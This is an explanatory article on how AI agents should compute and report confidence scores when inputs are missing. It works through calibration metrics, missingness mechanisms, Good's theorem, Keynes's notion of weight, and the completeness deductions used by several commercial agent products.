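# Confidence scores for agent decisions made on incomplete inputs

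## Confidence, calibration and missing inputs

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in steps. It looks up records, calls other software ("tools"), reads the results and makes decisions based on them. It often has to decide while some of the information is missing. A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 attached to a decision and read as the probability that the decision is correct. A score of 0.9 on "approve this refund" means that approval has a 90% chance of being right, given the information the agent had.

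People and downstream programs use an agent's confidence score to decide what to do next. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe confidence in a chain of models as the signal for whether to act, ask the user or stop. They also observe that two models which are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable. If one gives low scores to its wrong answers and the other expresses equal confidence in every answer, only the first model's scores help people find the answers that need checking.

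### Calibration on ten decisions

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the decisions given confidence 0.8, 80% are right. It belongs to many decisions taken together, since any single decision is simply right or wrong. Measuring it takes two facts about each decision, the score and whether the decision was right. (A language model's score may come from the probabilities of its words or from a number it gives on request.)

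Suppose an agent makes ten decisions, five with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6. The last column shows what would have happened if it had given all ten a confidence of 0.7.

| Decision | Confidence | Outcome (1 = right) | Squared difference | Squared difference at a constant 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
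| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.145 | 0.210 |

The agent is overconfident because its average confidence, 0.75, is higher than its accuracy, 0.70. The difference of 0.05 is the calibration gap. The gap is small because two larger errors partly cancel. All five decisions made at 0.9 confidence were right, so those scores were 0.1 too low. Only two of the five made at 0.6 were right, so those scores were 0.2 too high.

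Expected calibration error (ECE) stops such errors from cancelling. To compute it, sort the decisions into bins by confidence, take the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the distances, weighting each bin by its share of the decisions. Here that gives

ECE = (5/10) × |1.0 − 0.9| + (5/10) × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15.

The ECE depends on how the decisions are binned. With all ten decisions in one bin, it drops to 0.05. Small samples also distort it. In a bin of five decisions, accuracy can be 80% or 100% but not 90%, so even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.9 would show an error of at least 0.1. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the choice of bins can change how methods rank. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without its bins and number of decisions.

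The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so it needs no bins. Lower is better. Decision 1 contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and decision 10 contributes (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. The ten contributions add up to 1.45, so the Brier score is 0.145. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected score is best when the reported probabilities match the true frequencies.

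### Telling right decisions from wrong ones

The agent that puts 0.7 on everything is right 70% of the time, so its confidence equals its accuracy and its ECE is exactly 0. That is better than the original agent's ECE of 0.15, but the scores are useless because nobody could tell from them which three decisions to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make this point with the same figure of 0.7, and warn that anyone can push ECE towards zero by reporting the overall accuracy as the confidence every time.

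The Brier score exposes the trick: 0.210 for the constant score against 0.145 for the varied one. A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973, and that Lin and colleagues restate, shows where the difference comes from. It splits the Brier score into three parts:

- Reliability is the average squared distance between confidence and accuracy in each group. For the ten decisions it is (0.1² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.025, and for the constant score it is 0.
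- Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. It is (0.3² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.090 for the ten decisions and again 0 for the constant score.
- The base-rate term depends only on overall accuracy, and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.210 for both.

Resolution improves a score, so it is subtracted, and the total for the ten decisions is 0.025 − 0.090 + 0.210 = 0.145. The original agent's poor calibration adds 0.025 to the total, but its ability to separate easy decisions from hard ones takes off 0.090.

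AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of this sorting of right decisions from wrong ones on its own. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right decision and one wrong decision are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet is won, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right decision has higher confidence than every wrong one.

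In the table, seven right decisions and three wrong ones make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong decision. The five right decisions at 0.9 score higher than all three wrong ones, which gives 15 wins. The two right decisions at 0.6 tie with all three wrong ones, and these six ties count as half a win each, which adds 3. The AUROC is 18/21, or about 0.86. For the constant score, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

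AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it misses the calibration errors that ECE measures. Halving every confidence in the table leaves the AUROC at 0.86 but raises the ECE to 0.325, and the scores can no longer be read as probabilities. A usable score has to pass tests of both ranking and calibration.

Developers seldom publish calibration figures for their models' confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of ability and safety results but no calibration figures. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey. The older GPT-4 report did discuss calibration.

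### How an agent's inputs go missing

The simplest case of a missing input is a blank field in a record. In *Handling imperfection*, Hagn, Heinrich and colleagues trace gaps and errors in data to broken sensors, half-finished survey responses and values that have gone out of date. Software often fills a blank with an estimate before passing the record on, a step known as imputation. Hagn and colleagues point out that this can turn missing data into inaccurate data, because the estimate may be wrong. Unless the record notes the substitution, whatever reads it next cannot tell that a value was missing.

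Tools can also introduce gaps in an agent's inputs. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added nine kinds of failure to existing tests of tool-using agents. Six produce an error the agent can see: a timeout, a rate limit, a server error, a rejected login, a malformed response or a changed data format. The other three are silent, because the tool returns partial data, stale values or factual errors in a response that looks normal. Across seven models and ten sets of tasks, success rates fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by as much as 46.7 percentage points. The smallest drops were within the noise, and the test was deliberately harsh, since calls subject to random failure had only a 60% chance of returning a clean result. The models were open-weight and well behind the best of late 2026.

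In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) made sure that every task still had some route to the correct answer, such as a retry or a second source, but the best of their twelve models solved only 51% of the tasks. They stress that an agent cannot directly tell whether a returned field is stale or whether an error will clear on the next attempt.

A search tool, by contrast, returns only the documents it found, and its results don't show when a document that would have settled the question is missing.

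Users also leave out facts that an agent needs. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes long answers with citations. In 203 cases, a researcher reworded a query after seeing an answer, and in 176 of these the final version added information missing from the first. The first version left out the scope, such as a period or a place, in 45% of those 176 cases, a precise technical term in 37% and a preference about the answer in 33%. Three people are a small sample, but the omissions don't look unusual. When Wen and colleagues gave agents queries with such details removed, the agents tended to fill the gaps with assumptions from their training, and often went ahead without asking even when they had detected that something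 was missing.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) offers a reason why these omissions are hard to catch. Unlike an ambiguous request, whose competing readings a careful reader can spot in the text, a request that leaves out a needed fact gives no sign that anything is missing. A model can silently assume a value and answer confidently.

An agent can record a gap such as a blank field or a timeout. The record of which inputs are present and which are absent in a given case is called the missingness pattern, or mask. A method for computing confidence can use the mask, and a test of the method should examine each pattern separately, because errors on one pattern can cancel out errors on another. The mask records a stale value as present, so a confidence score can at most reflect how often such undetected gaps occur.

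### Why inputs are missing

Two cases can have the same mask for different reasons. The reason inputs are missing is called the missingness mechanism, and the statistician Donald Rubin sorted these mechanisms into three classes in 1976. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a section of Stef van Buuren's textbook *Flexible Imputation of Missing Data*, illustrates the classes with a weighing scale.

If the scale's battery runs out, readings are missing completely at random (MCAR), because every object had the same chance of going unrecorded. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and the surface is recorded, the gaps depend only on observed values. This is called missing at random (MAR), although the gaps are random only among readings taken on the same surface. If the scale fails more often with heavy objects, the gaps depend on the unrecorded weights themselves, and the data are missing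 not at random (MNAR).

The mechanism determines what an agent can infer from a gap. With a dead battery, the gap provides no information about the weight. With soft surfaces, the agent can estimate a missing weight from other objects on the same surface. With heavy objects, the gap is itself evidence that the object was heavy, but the agent cannot tell from the recorded weights alone how strong that evidence is. For this last case, the textbook recommends learning more about why values are missing, or trying several assumptions to see how much the results change.

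### A payment with one field missing

Suppose an agent reviews online payments using five fields: the amount, the merchant, the billing address, the account's payment history and a device check, which compares the phone or computer in use with those the customer has used before. This setup is fairly realistic, since *Detecting Credit Card Fraud via Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks with Graph Attention* (2025) treats an unfamiliar device as a possible sign of fraud and uses real card transactions with a high share of missing values in some fields. In *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, Gabani (2026) found no published calibration figures for such a system in 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation, though there is little public work on banks' own card screening. The figures here are invented to keep the arithmetic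 easy.

For one payment, the device check times out. Given the four fields that did arrive, the payment is legitimate with probability 0.90. The agent approves any payment that is more likely legitimate than not, so it would approve this one. (A real system would set its threshold by the cost of each kind of mistake.) Among payments with the same values in those four fields, the device matches with probability 0.85. A match would raise the probability that the payment is legitimate to 0.98, and a mismatch would lower it to about 0.447.

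These figures have to fit together, and a thousand such payments show that they do. The device matches in 850 of them, and 98% of those, or 833, are legitimate. It fails to match in the other 150, of which 67 are legitimate, and 67/150 is about 0.447. That makes 900 legitimate payments in the thousand. As a weighted average,

0.85 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.447 ≈ 0.833 + 0.067 = 0.90.

The probability before the check must equal the average of the probabilities after it, weighted by how likely each result is. If the mismatch figure had been 0.30, the average would have been 0.878, and the 0.90 would have been wrong.

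All this assumes that the timeout is an ordinary outage, unrelated to what the check would have found. If fraudsters had learned to block the check, whether it timed out would depend on the result it would have returned. The probability of a mismatch would then be higher than 0.15, and 0.90 would be too high.

The device check would overturn the approval if it found a mismatch and leave it in place otherwise. *Missing Value Uncertainty*, by Burnett, Ganguli and colleagues, describes a security analyst who watches a possible threat through a partly failed sensor network and must either act at once or spend resources on finding out more. The payment agent must likewise decide whether to approve the payment now or wait for the device check. It must also decide whether to report a confidence of 0.90 or something lower because a field is blank.

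## What confidence should do when an input is missing

The payment agent should report 0.90 if the timeout is an ordinary outage. The blank field doesn't justify a lower score, because 0.90 is already an average over both results the device check could have returned, including the 15% chance of a mismatch. If the agent cut the score to 0.75 out of caution, 90% of the payments it approved at 0.75 would still be legitimate, so the score would be 0.15 too low.

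The same calculation works for any missing input. Write x for the inputs that arrived, z for the missing one and y for a possible answer, here "legitimate" or "fraudulent". The probability of an answer given the inputs that arrived is

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z),

where the bar means "given" and the sum runs over every value z could have. The confidence score is this probability for the answer the agent acts on.

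### When absence is evidence

The formula doesn't use the fact that z is missing, which the agent knows. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, therefore distinguish the probability of the outcome given only the observed values from its probability given both the observed values and the missingness pattern. Their example is a model that predicts severe brain injury partly from whether the patient takes blood thinners. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to answer, so a missing answer raises the probability of injury.

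A missing document can work the same way in the payment example. Suppose the agent asks the customer for a bank statement showing the billing address. Of a thousand payments like this one, 900 are legitimate, and 720 of those customers send a statement by the deadline. Of the 100 fraudsters, 10 send one. That leaves 270 payments with no statement, of which 180 are legitimate, so the probability that such a payment is legitimate is 180/270, or about 0.67. For a payment with a statement, it is 720/730, or about 0.99, even before the agent reads the statement.

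An agent that ignored the pattern would give all thousand payments a score of 0.90. Its average would be correct, but its scores would be 0.23 too high wherever the statement was missing. Using the pattern lowers the Brier score from 0.090 to about 0.070. Catoire and colleagues make the general point that a forecast that can use the pattern has more information, so its best achievable error is lower whenever the pattern helps predict the outcome.

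A missing input can also make an agent more confident. Suppose payments are initially as likely to be fraudulent as legitimate, and the response rates are the same as before. Of 550 payments with no statement, 450 are fraudulent, so the agent can decline them with confidence 0.82, up from 0.50.

It is hard to guess whether a missing input suggests higher or lower risk. In Catoire and colleagues' records of 678 accident patients in Bordeaux, the oxygen reading was missing for 33% of those with severe injuries and 14% of the rest. By their counts, 40% of the patients with no reading had severe injuries, against 18% of those with one. Yet they suggest that hospital staff may skip the reading when a patient looks stable, which on its own would make a missing reading reassuring.

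The pattern becomes misleading when the reasons for the gaps change, a problem that Catoire and colleagues call missingness shift. If the page for uploading statements breaks, no statements arrive, and the agent gives a score of 0.67 to payments of which 90% are legitimate. A score that ignored the pattern would correctly stay at 0.90. Since an agent's tools change often, this is a serious objection to using the pattern. The agent can partly address it by recording why an input is missing when it can tell. "Upload page down" and "customer did not reply" can then lead to different scores.

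### Why confidence might be expected to fall

It seems natural that an agent should be less confident when it knows less. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. A calibrated confidence score matches accuracy.
2. An agent that has an input can always ignore it, so having the input cannot make its best decisions less accurate on average.
3. Removing the input therefore cannot make its best decisions more accurate on average, and may make them less accurate.
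4. Average confidence over many decisions should therefore fall, or at least not rise, when the input is removed.
5. Confidence in each single decision should therefore fall when its input is missing.

The conclusion about averages is correct for an agent that reasons well. The conclusion about single decisions does not follow from it.

### The result about averages

Let a be the best decision without the missing input. Whatever value z turns out to have, the agent can still choose a, so the best decision given z is at least as likely to be right as a is. Averaging over the values of z gives

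P(a | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(a | x, z) ≤ Σ P(z | x) × max P(y | x, z),

where "max" picks the most probable answer for each z. The left side is the confidence without the input, and the right side is the average confidence with it.

The table shows this calculation for the device check, again assuming an ordinary outage. Its last column gives the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible answers. With two possible answers, entropy is 0 bits when one is certain and 1 bit when they are equally likely.

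| Device check | Share of payments | Probability legitimate | Better decision | Probability that it is right | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | all | 0.90 | approve | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Match | 85% | 0.98 | approve | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Mismatch | 15% | 0.447 | decline | 0.553 | 0.99 |
| Average over both results | all | 0.90 | | 0.916 | 0.27 |

Revealing the check raises the average probability of a right decision from 0.90 to about 0.916. All of that gain comes from the 150 mismatches in a thousand payments. Declining those payments is right 83 times, whereas approving them would have been right 67 times. The other 850 payments get the same decision with or without the check.

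If no result of the check could change the decision, the average would not move. Suppose a mismatch lowered the probability only to 0.60 and a match raised it to 0.953. With or without the check, the agent would approve every payment and be right 90% of the time.

The statistician I. J. Good published a more general version of this proof in 1967, which Torsell (2024) sets out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Good let each combination of decision and fact have its own value, and showed that looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers the expected value of the choice. With a value of 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, Good's theorem becomes the inequality above. With other values, it covers a payment system in which letting a fraud through costs more than turning away an honest customer.

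Good's theorem has conditions, and Schwarz regards it as plainly false without them in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. Gathering the evidence must take no money, time or other resources, looking at it must not change the facts the decision depends on, and the agent must update its probabilities correctly. Real agents can violate all of these conditions. Waiting for the device check may lose the sale, and a language model may misread an extra document and perform worse than it would have without it.

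Average entropy cannot rise either. Plotted against the probability of one answer, entropy forms an arch that is 0 at each end and peaks at a probability of 0.5. A straight line between two points on the arch runs below it. The average of the entropies at 0.98 and 0.447 lies on such a line, directly below the point on the arch at 0.90, so the average is only 0.27, while the entropy at 0.90 is 0.47. Entropy is the more sensitive of the two measures because its average falls whenever the input could change the probability at all, even if no result could change the decision.

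### Why it fails in single cases

After a mismatch, the agent's confidence in its better decision falls from 0.90 to about 0.55. This drop is correct because the agent has learned something true and relevant. Removing that input would therefore raise its confidence from about 0.55 to 0.90. A test that required confidence to be lower whenever a check is missing would fail a perfect agent on 15% of these payments.

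Evidence reduces entropy on average over all the observations that might have been made, but a particular observation can raise it. It is easy to mistake the average result for a rule about every case. *George and the NIE* (2007) illustrates the mistake with an argument about a US intelligence report on Iran, starting from a belief that Iran probably has an active nuclear weapons programme. The argument is that evidence reduces entropy, so the report cannot have made the programme less likely, since that would bring the probability closer to one half. The report must therefore have made the programme more likely, whatever its contents. Specialists make this mistake too. In *A Note About Negative Information*, Gureckis (2021) admits to having insisted on Twitter that the information gained from an observation is never negative, although a table in one of Gureckis's own papers included a case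 where it was.

### Van Buuren's criterion

Stef van Buuren, whose textbook supplied the example of the weighing scale, argues in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) that a language model's uncertainty should increase with the amount of information missing from its input text. This standard comes from multiple imputation, a method that Rubin set out in 1987. A statistician fills each gap several times with different plausible values, analyses every completed copy of the data, and uses the spread of the results to measure the uncertainty that the gaps cause.

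For the payment, 20 copies would contain about 17 matches, each with a probability of 0.98, and 3 mismatches, each with a probability of 0.447. The average across all 20 is 0.90, which is the correct score. Filling the gap once with the likeliest value, a match, would give 0.98, which is 0.08 too high because it ignores the possibility of a mismatch. Van Buuren calls a method that suppresses uncertainty in this way improper, and gives the example of researchers who undercount obesity because they replace missing body-mass figures with averages, which are seldom extreme.

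Van Buuren treats a language model's repeated answers as the counterpart of the completed copies. On this view, the model implicitly fills in the missing text each time it answers. Because the answers are words, entropy replaces variance as the measure of spread. The comparison is suggestive, but if the model does fill in the text, it does so internally, and nobody can check whether that text is plausible.

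The criterion agrees with the result proved above if it is read as a claim about averages and "missing information" means information relevant to the answer. Multiple imputation meets the second condition automatically, because blank fields that don't affect the answer add no spread, however many there are. An agent that became less sure every time an irrelevant field went missing would be miscalibrated.

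The criterion is too strict when applied to each case separately. Van Buuren also defines a resolution ratio for single questions, the fraction of the original entropy that the context removes, and sets it to 0 whenever the context raises entropy. A mismatch on the device check raises entropy from 0.47 to 0.99 bits, so it would get a ratio of 0, the same as a check with no bearing on the payment. The ratio averaged over both results would be about 0.59, although the check removes only 43% of the entropy on average. Informative gaps are also a problem because the missing bank statement made the agent surer of fraud in the payments that began at even odds. Van Buuren leaves other missingness mechanisms to future work.

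The paper goes on to prefer entropy to confidence, because in its experiment agreement among a model's repeated answers stayed high while accuracy collapsed. That is good evidence against using sampling agreement to estimate confidence, but it doesn't make entropy a substitute for the probability of being right. Suppose one decision has two possible answers, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and another has a leading answer at 0.6 and forty others at 0.01 each. The entropies are about 1.0 and 3.1 bits, but the best answer has a 60% chance of being right in both cases.

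### Probability and the weight of evidence

If all five fields arrive for a second payment and its probability also comes out at 0.90, it deserves the same confidence score as the payment with the missing device check. Yet the payment with the missing check seems less settled. The two differ in what the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, called weight. For Keynes, the probability of a conclusion depends on the balance between evidence for and against it, while its weight depends on how much relevant evidence there is altogether. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but on his account it always adds weight.

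Keynes used two urns to show that equal probabilities can rest on different amounts of evidence. One urn contains equal numbers of black and white balls, and the other contains them in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing a white ball is one half for both, but the evidence has more weight for the first urn. This difference affects how much the chance changes with new evidence. After a white ball is drawn and put back, the chance that the next is white is still one half for the first urn, but it rises to two thirds for the second if every proportion was equally likely at the start.

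Keynes denied that a conclusion with more weight, meaning more evidence behind it, is "more likely to be right" than one with the same probability and less weight. If an agent's scores are calibrated, 90% of the decisions scored 0.90 should be right whether the agent had four fields or five. Lowering a score because the evidence is thin mixes weight into a number that is supposed to be a probability.

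*Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* reports an objection from Jochen Runde that weight does not always grow with new evidence, because new evidence may reveal how limited the existing evidence is. If the payment agent discovers that the customer has a second account, it knows more than before, but it also knows that the customer's payment history it holds is incomplete.

Good's theorem suggests a practical use for weight, though Keynes doubted it had much. Weight makes no difference to the choice between approving and declining on the evidence in hand, but the missing evidence matters to an agent that can wait for it. Before Good, Ramsey had proved that free information is beneficial on average, in a note published sixty years after his death (*Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, 1990).

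### One number or two

US intelligence agencies have tried reporting both. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive better known as ICD 203, sets rules for the agencies' written analysis. Analysts express likelihood on a fixed scale, where "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. They may separately state their confidence in the judgement, which is based on factors such as the quantity and quality of their sources. To avoid confusion, they must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. The directive's "likelihood" corresponds to what a confidence score expresses, and its "confidence" is closer to Keynes's weight. An analyst reporting on the payment might write that it is very likely legitimate, then add in a new sentence that confidence in this judgement is moderate because the device check failed.

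The practice has not gone well, according to a 2019 paper from the US government's National Intelligence University (NIU, released 2024). Agencies agreed on three levels (low, moderate and high) but not on the criteria for each. All of them put the quality of the sources first, but some also considered the number of assumptions or the difficulty of the question. "Moderate" seemed to have become the default. Seeing both scales in one sentence confused senior readers. This led to guidance in 2013 and then to the rule in the directive, but the confusion continued.

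NIU also argues that the two scales are not fully independent. For example, it would be nonsensical to report with low confidence that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow. That seems right for an invasion, where only strong evidence could justify near-certainty, but it is less convincing for events with an extreme base rate. If 999 in 1,000 card payments are legitimate, an agent that knows nothing else about a payment can be almost certain that it is legitimate, even though a single suspicious field could overturn that judgement.

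When an agent has to decide now, a single probability is enough as a confidence score. The agent needs only that and an estimate of how harmful each kind of mistake would be, and anyone can later check the probability against outcomes. A vague second rating adds little, and combining it with the probability would make the probability less well calibrated.

The case for a second number is stronger when the agent can still wait, ask or look again, because a confidence of 0.90 alone doesn't distinguish the payment with the missing check from the one with all five fields. The intelligence agencies' experience suggests that the second number needs an exact definition that can be tested against outcomes. One candidate is stability, the probability that the decision would stay the same if the check came back. It is 0.85 for the payment with the missing check. Another is the expected gain in accuracy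 from waiting, which is 0.016 for that payment and zero for the complete one.

The expected gain also helps decide when to stop gathering evidence, a problem Keynes found very confusing. If a right decision is worth $100 more than a wrong one, whichever way the agent errs, the device check is worth about $1.60 per payment. The agent should wait for the check only if the delay costs less than that.

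## Completeness scores and deductions for missing data

Completeness is the share of a decision's required inputs that are present. It is much easier to compute than stability or the expected gain from waiting, which both depend on what the missing input would probably have shown. The payment with the failed device check has four of its five fields, so its completeness is 0.80. Reporting completeness next to a confidence score is helpful, but using it to lower the score usually makes the score less accurate unless somebody fits the adjustment to past outcomes.

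### Counting what is present

A plain count of completeness treats every field as equally important. IBM's *Data quality scores* illustrates this with a table of records in which 3% of names, 5% of email addresses and 3% of phone numbers are missing. A weighted count gives each input a weight, with all the weights totaling 1, and adds up the weights of the inputs that are present. If a payment is missing only its device check, which has a weight of 0.30, its completeness is 0.70.

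Rig Security's *Confidence* documents a weighted count for a tool that scores security risks. The tool has five areas of input, with weights from 10% to 30%. A user who supplies one of the two inputs on basic severity (30%) and both inputs on how easily attackers could exploit the flaw (25%) gets

0.30 × 1/2 + 0.25 × 2/2 = 0.40.

Rig Security calls this number confidence, but it measures how much of the risk score rests on real data rather than default values. A confidence of 40% doesn't mean the score has a 40% chance of being right. The company sensibly leaves the risk score unchanged when inputs are missing. However, a sample response contains an error: it shows a confidence of 0.55 for two inputs, although the formula allows at most 0.35. The error matters because the company's sample code allows a high risk score to open a ticket without human review once confidence reaches 0.55.

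Fixed weights are a simplification, since the same gap can matter a lot in one case and hardly at all in another. Verisk's *Scoring Methodology*, which covers data on insured property, gives more weight to missing construction details where buildings vary widely and where the hazard affects some building types more than others.

Completeness can also show how far the missing inputs could move a score. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well merchants' websites serve AI shopping agents, scoring each site on the checks that could be carried out. Two sites scored 50.0. On one, a barrier against bots hid so many pages that the score was based on 15% of the checks by weight. That site had earned 7.5 of 15 possible points, and the other 85 were unknown, so its full score could be anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5. The other site's score was based on 90%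 of the checks, so its full score could be anywhere from 45 to 55. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that make long videos, recommends reporting which evidence is missing, because removing evidence can raise a score as well as lower it.

### Subtracting and multiplying

Two common ways to build missing data into the confidence score itself are to subtract a fixed amount for each gap and to multiply the score by completeness. The table shows both methods applied to the payment, starting from either the calibrated score of 0.90 or a score of 0.98 that assumes the device matched.

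| Starting score | Adjustment | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | none | 0.90 | none |
| 0.90 | subtract 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 too low |
| 0.90 | multiply by 4/5 | 0.72 | 0.18 too low |
| 0.98 | none | 0.98 | 0.08 too high |
| 0.98 | subtract 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 too low |
| 0.98 | multiply by 4/5 | 0.784 | 0.116 too low |

Multiplying 0.90 by 4/5 counts the missing field twice, because the 0.90 already includes the 15% chance of a mismatch. The score of 0.98 ignores that chance and needs correcting, but the right multiplier is 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. That multiplier depends on how likely a mismatch is and how much it would matter, and a count of fields measures neither. If the payment form gains five irrelevant fields, all filled in, completeness rises from 4/5 to 9/10 and the multiplied score rises from 0.72 to 0.81, although the agent has learned nothing new about the payment.

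Multiplying also pulls every score towards zero, which makes little sense for a choice between two answers. An approval with confidence 0.60 drops to 0.48 when one field of five is missing. Taken literally, 0.48 means the agent should decline the payment.

Multiplication is correct when each factor is the probability that one step worked and the result needs every step. Layerup's *Confidence Engine*, the documentation of an AI agent for insurers, describes a scanned document in a foreign language. If reading the scan and translating it are each 90% accurate, about 81% of the facts come through both steps correctly. This assumes the two kinds of error are unrelated. Depending on how much they overlap, the true share could be from 80% to 90%.

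### Fitting a deduction to past outcomes

A deduction helps when the starting score ignores the missing data. Subtracting 0.08 from 0.98 gives the right score for this payment, but another payment may need a different deduction. If a match were only 60% likely, and the probability that the payment is legitimate were 0.95 after a match and 0.20 after a mismatch, the right score would be 0.65, a deduction of 0.30 from 0.95.

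A deduction can also be justified when the absence of data is itself evidence, as with the missing bank statement. But the missing statement made the agent more confident about declining some payments, so an automatic deduction can lower a score that should rise.

Past outcomes can show how large a deduction should be. Suppose an agent gave 1,000 payments a score of 0.98. In 800 of them every field was present, and 98% were legitimate. In the other 200 the device check was missing, the software assumed a match, and 90% were legitimate. Altogether 964 were legitimate, so a correction based on the score alone would change 0.98 to 0.964 for every payment. That is 0.016 too low for the complete payments and 0.064 too high for the rest. A correction that also accounts for the missing check would leave the complete payments at 0.98 and deduct 0.08 from the others.

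The same method turns arbitrary points into a probability. If 184 of 200 past decisions with 70 points were right, a new decision with 70 points should get a confidence of 0.92. Isotonic regression does this across the whole range of points. It uses the points only to rank the decisions, then finds the accuracies that best fit the record without falling as points rise.

The method needs many outcomes. Five fields can be present or absent in 32 combinations, and some will be rare. An accuracy of 90% measured on 20 decisions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The fitted deduction also becomes wrong if data starts going missing for different reasons.

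Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, fitted confidence in this way for language models that read findings from emergency notes, and the ECE fell to 0.002. The result is less impressive because one of the two models made few errors to begin with. The fitted confidence also applied to whether the model had read each finding correctly, not to whether the final decision was right.

The study's main result comes from a test on 1,200 synthetic patients, using standard scores that sort patients into risk categories. A system that could ask a simulated clinician for missing findings chose the right category 99.4% of the time. When the same system assumed that missing findings were normal, accuracy fell to 91.2%, and it put 8.5% of patients in a category that was too low. Deducting points from the confidence in those decisions might have prompted someone to check them, but no deduction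 would have corrected the category.

### Rules in two products

Triage Warden uses an AI agent to judge security alerts such as suspicious emails. According to its *Confidence Scoring*, confidence starts at 0.5 and rises with each piece of evidence, with a further increase based on the number of pieces. It falls by 0.1 if something minor such as the sender's reputation is missing, by 0.2 if the attachment analysis is missing and by 0.3 if several tools failed.

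The printed example is a phishing email with five signs of fraud:

0.5 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.2.

Triage Warden gives the total as 1.0 and caps it at 0.99, but the numbers add up to 1.65. The largest deduction would lower that to 1.35, which is still above the cap, so the failure of several tools would not change the score. Adding points also treats related signs as separate evidence. Two of the five signs are failed checks of the sender's identity, which may well have the same cause. Triage Warden states that about 90% of verdicts with confidence 0.9 should be correct, but gives no results to support this.

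When a tool fails, the agent continues with the data it has, according to Triage Warden's *Triage Agent*. If too much is missing, it can return "inconclusive". The example of an inconclusive verdict in Triage Warden's *Verdict Types* has a confidence of 0.3 and lists the attachment analysis and the sender's reputation as missing. An analyst can use that list to see what to look for. The 0.3 is hard to interpret because "inconclusive" is not a judgement about the email that could later prove right or wrong.

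Layerup's agent reviews applications for disability insurance. Its score starts at 100 and loses points for missing pages, unreadable documents, conflicting facts and other problems. In Layerup's example cut-offs, the agent resolves cases scoring 90 or more, flags those from 75 to 89 for optional review and sends anything lower to a senior underwriter. If a critical fact is unavailable, the case goes to a person whatever its score. This last rule is good because the deduction for a missing fact might not be large enough to send the case to a person.

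The company argues that scores that are too high are more dangerous than ones that are too low. That is a reason to raise the threshold for automatic decisions rather than lower the scores.

Layerup presents a sample score of 72 as the traceable sum of every problem found. The sample lists only two areas. Consistency between documents scores 61 with a weight of 30%, and the quality of the extracted text scores 84 with a weight of 20%, so together they contribute 35.1 points. If the three unlisted areas had no problems, they would add 50, for a total of 85.1. Subtracting the two listed deductions, 22 and 11, directly from 100 gives 67, so neither method produces 72. Under the suggested cut-offs, review is optional at a score of 85, but a senior underwriter must take the case at 72.

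A second sample, in Layerup's *IDI Underwriting Agent*, does add up. Its total is 94.85, which the company prints as 94. The same document reports a Brier score of 0.009 and an ECE of 0.8% on synthetic test cases, with about 99% of recommendations correct. At that accuracy, assigning every recommendation a confidence of 0.99 would give a Brier score of 0.0099 and an ECE of zero, so the reported figures are little evidence that the score can identify incorrect recommendations.

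The ECE is also hard to reconcile with the spread of the scores. Layerup reports that 58.4% of the test cases were in the top tier, 28.7% in the middle and 12.9% at the bottom. With cut-offs of 90 and 75, the average score could be at most 94. If the average confidence was at most 0.94 and the accuracy was 0.99, the ECE must be at least 5%. The figures could be consistent if Layerup used much higher cut-offs or converted the scores to probabilities before computing the ECE.

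### When the agent does not know what is missing

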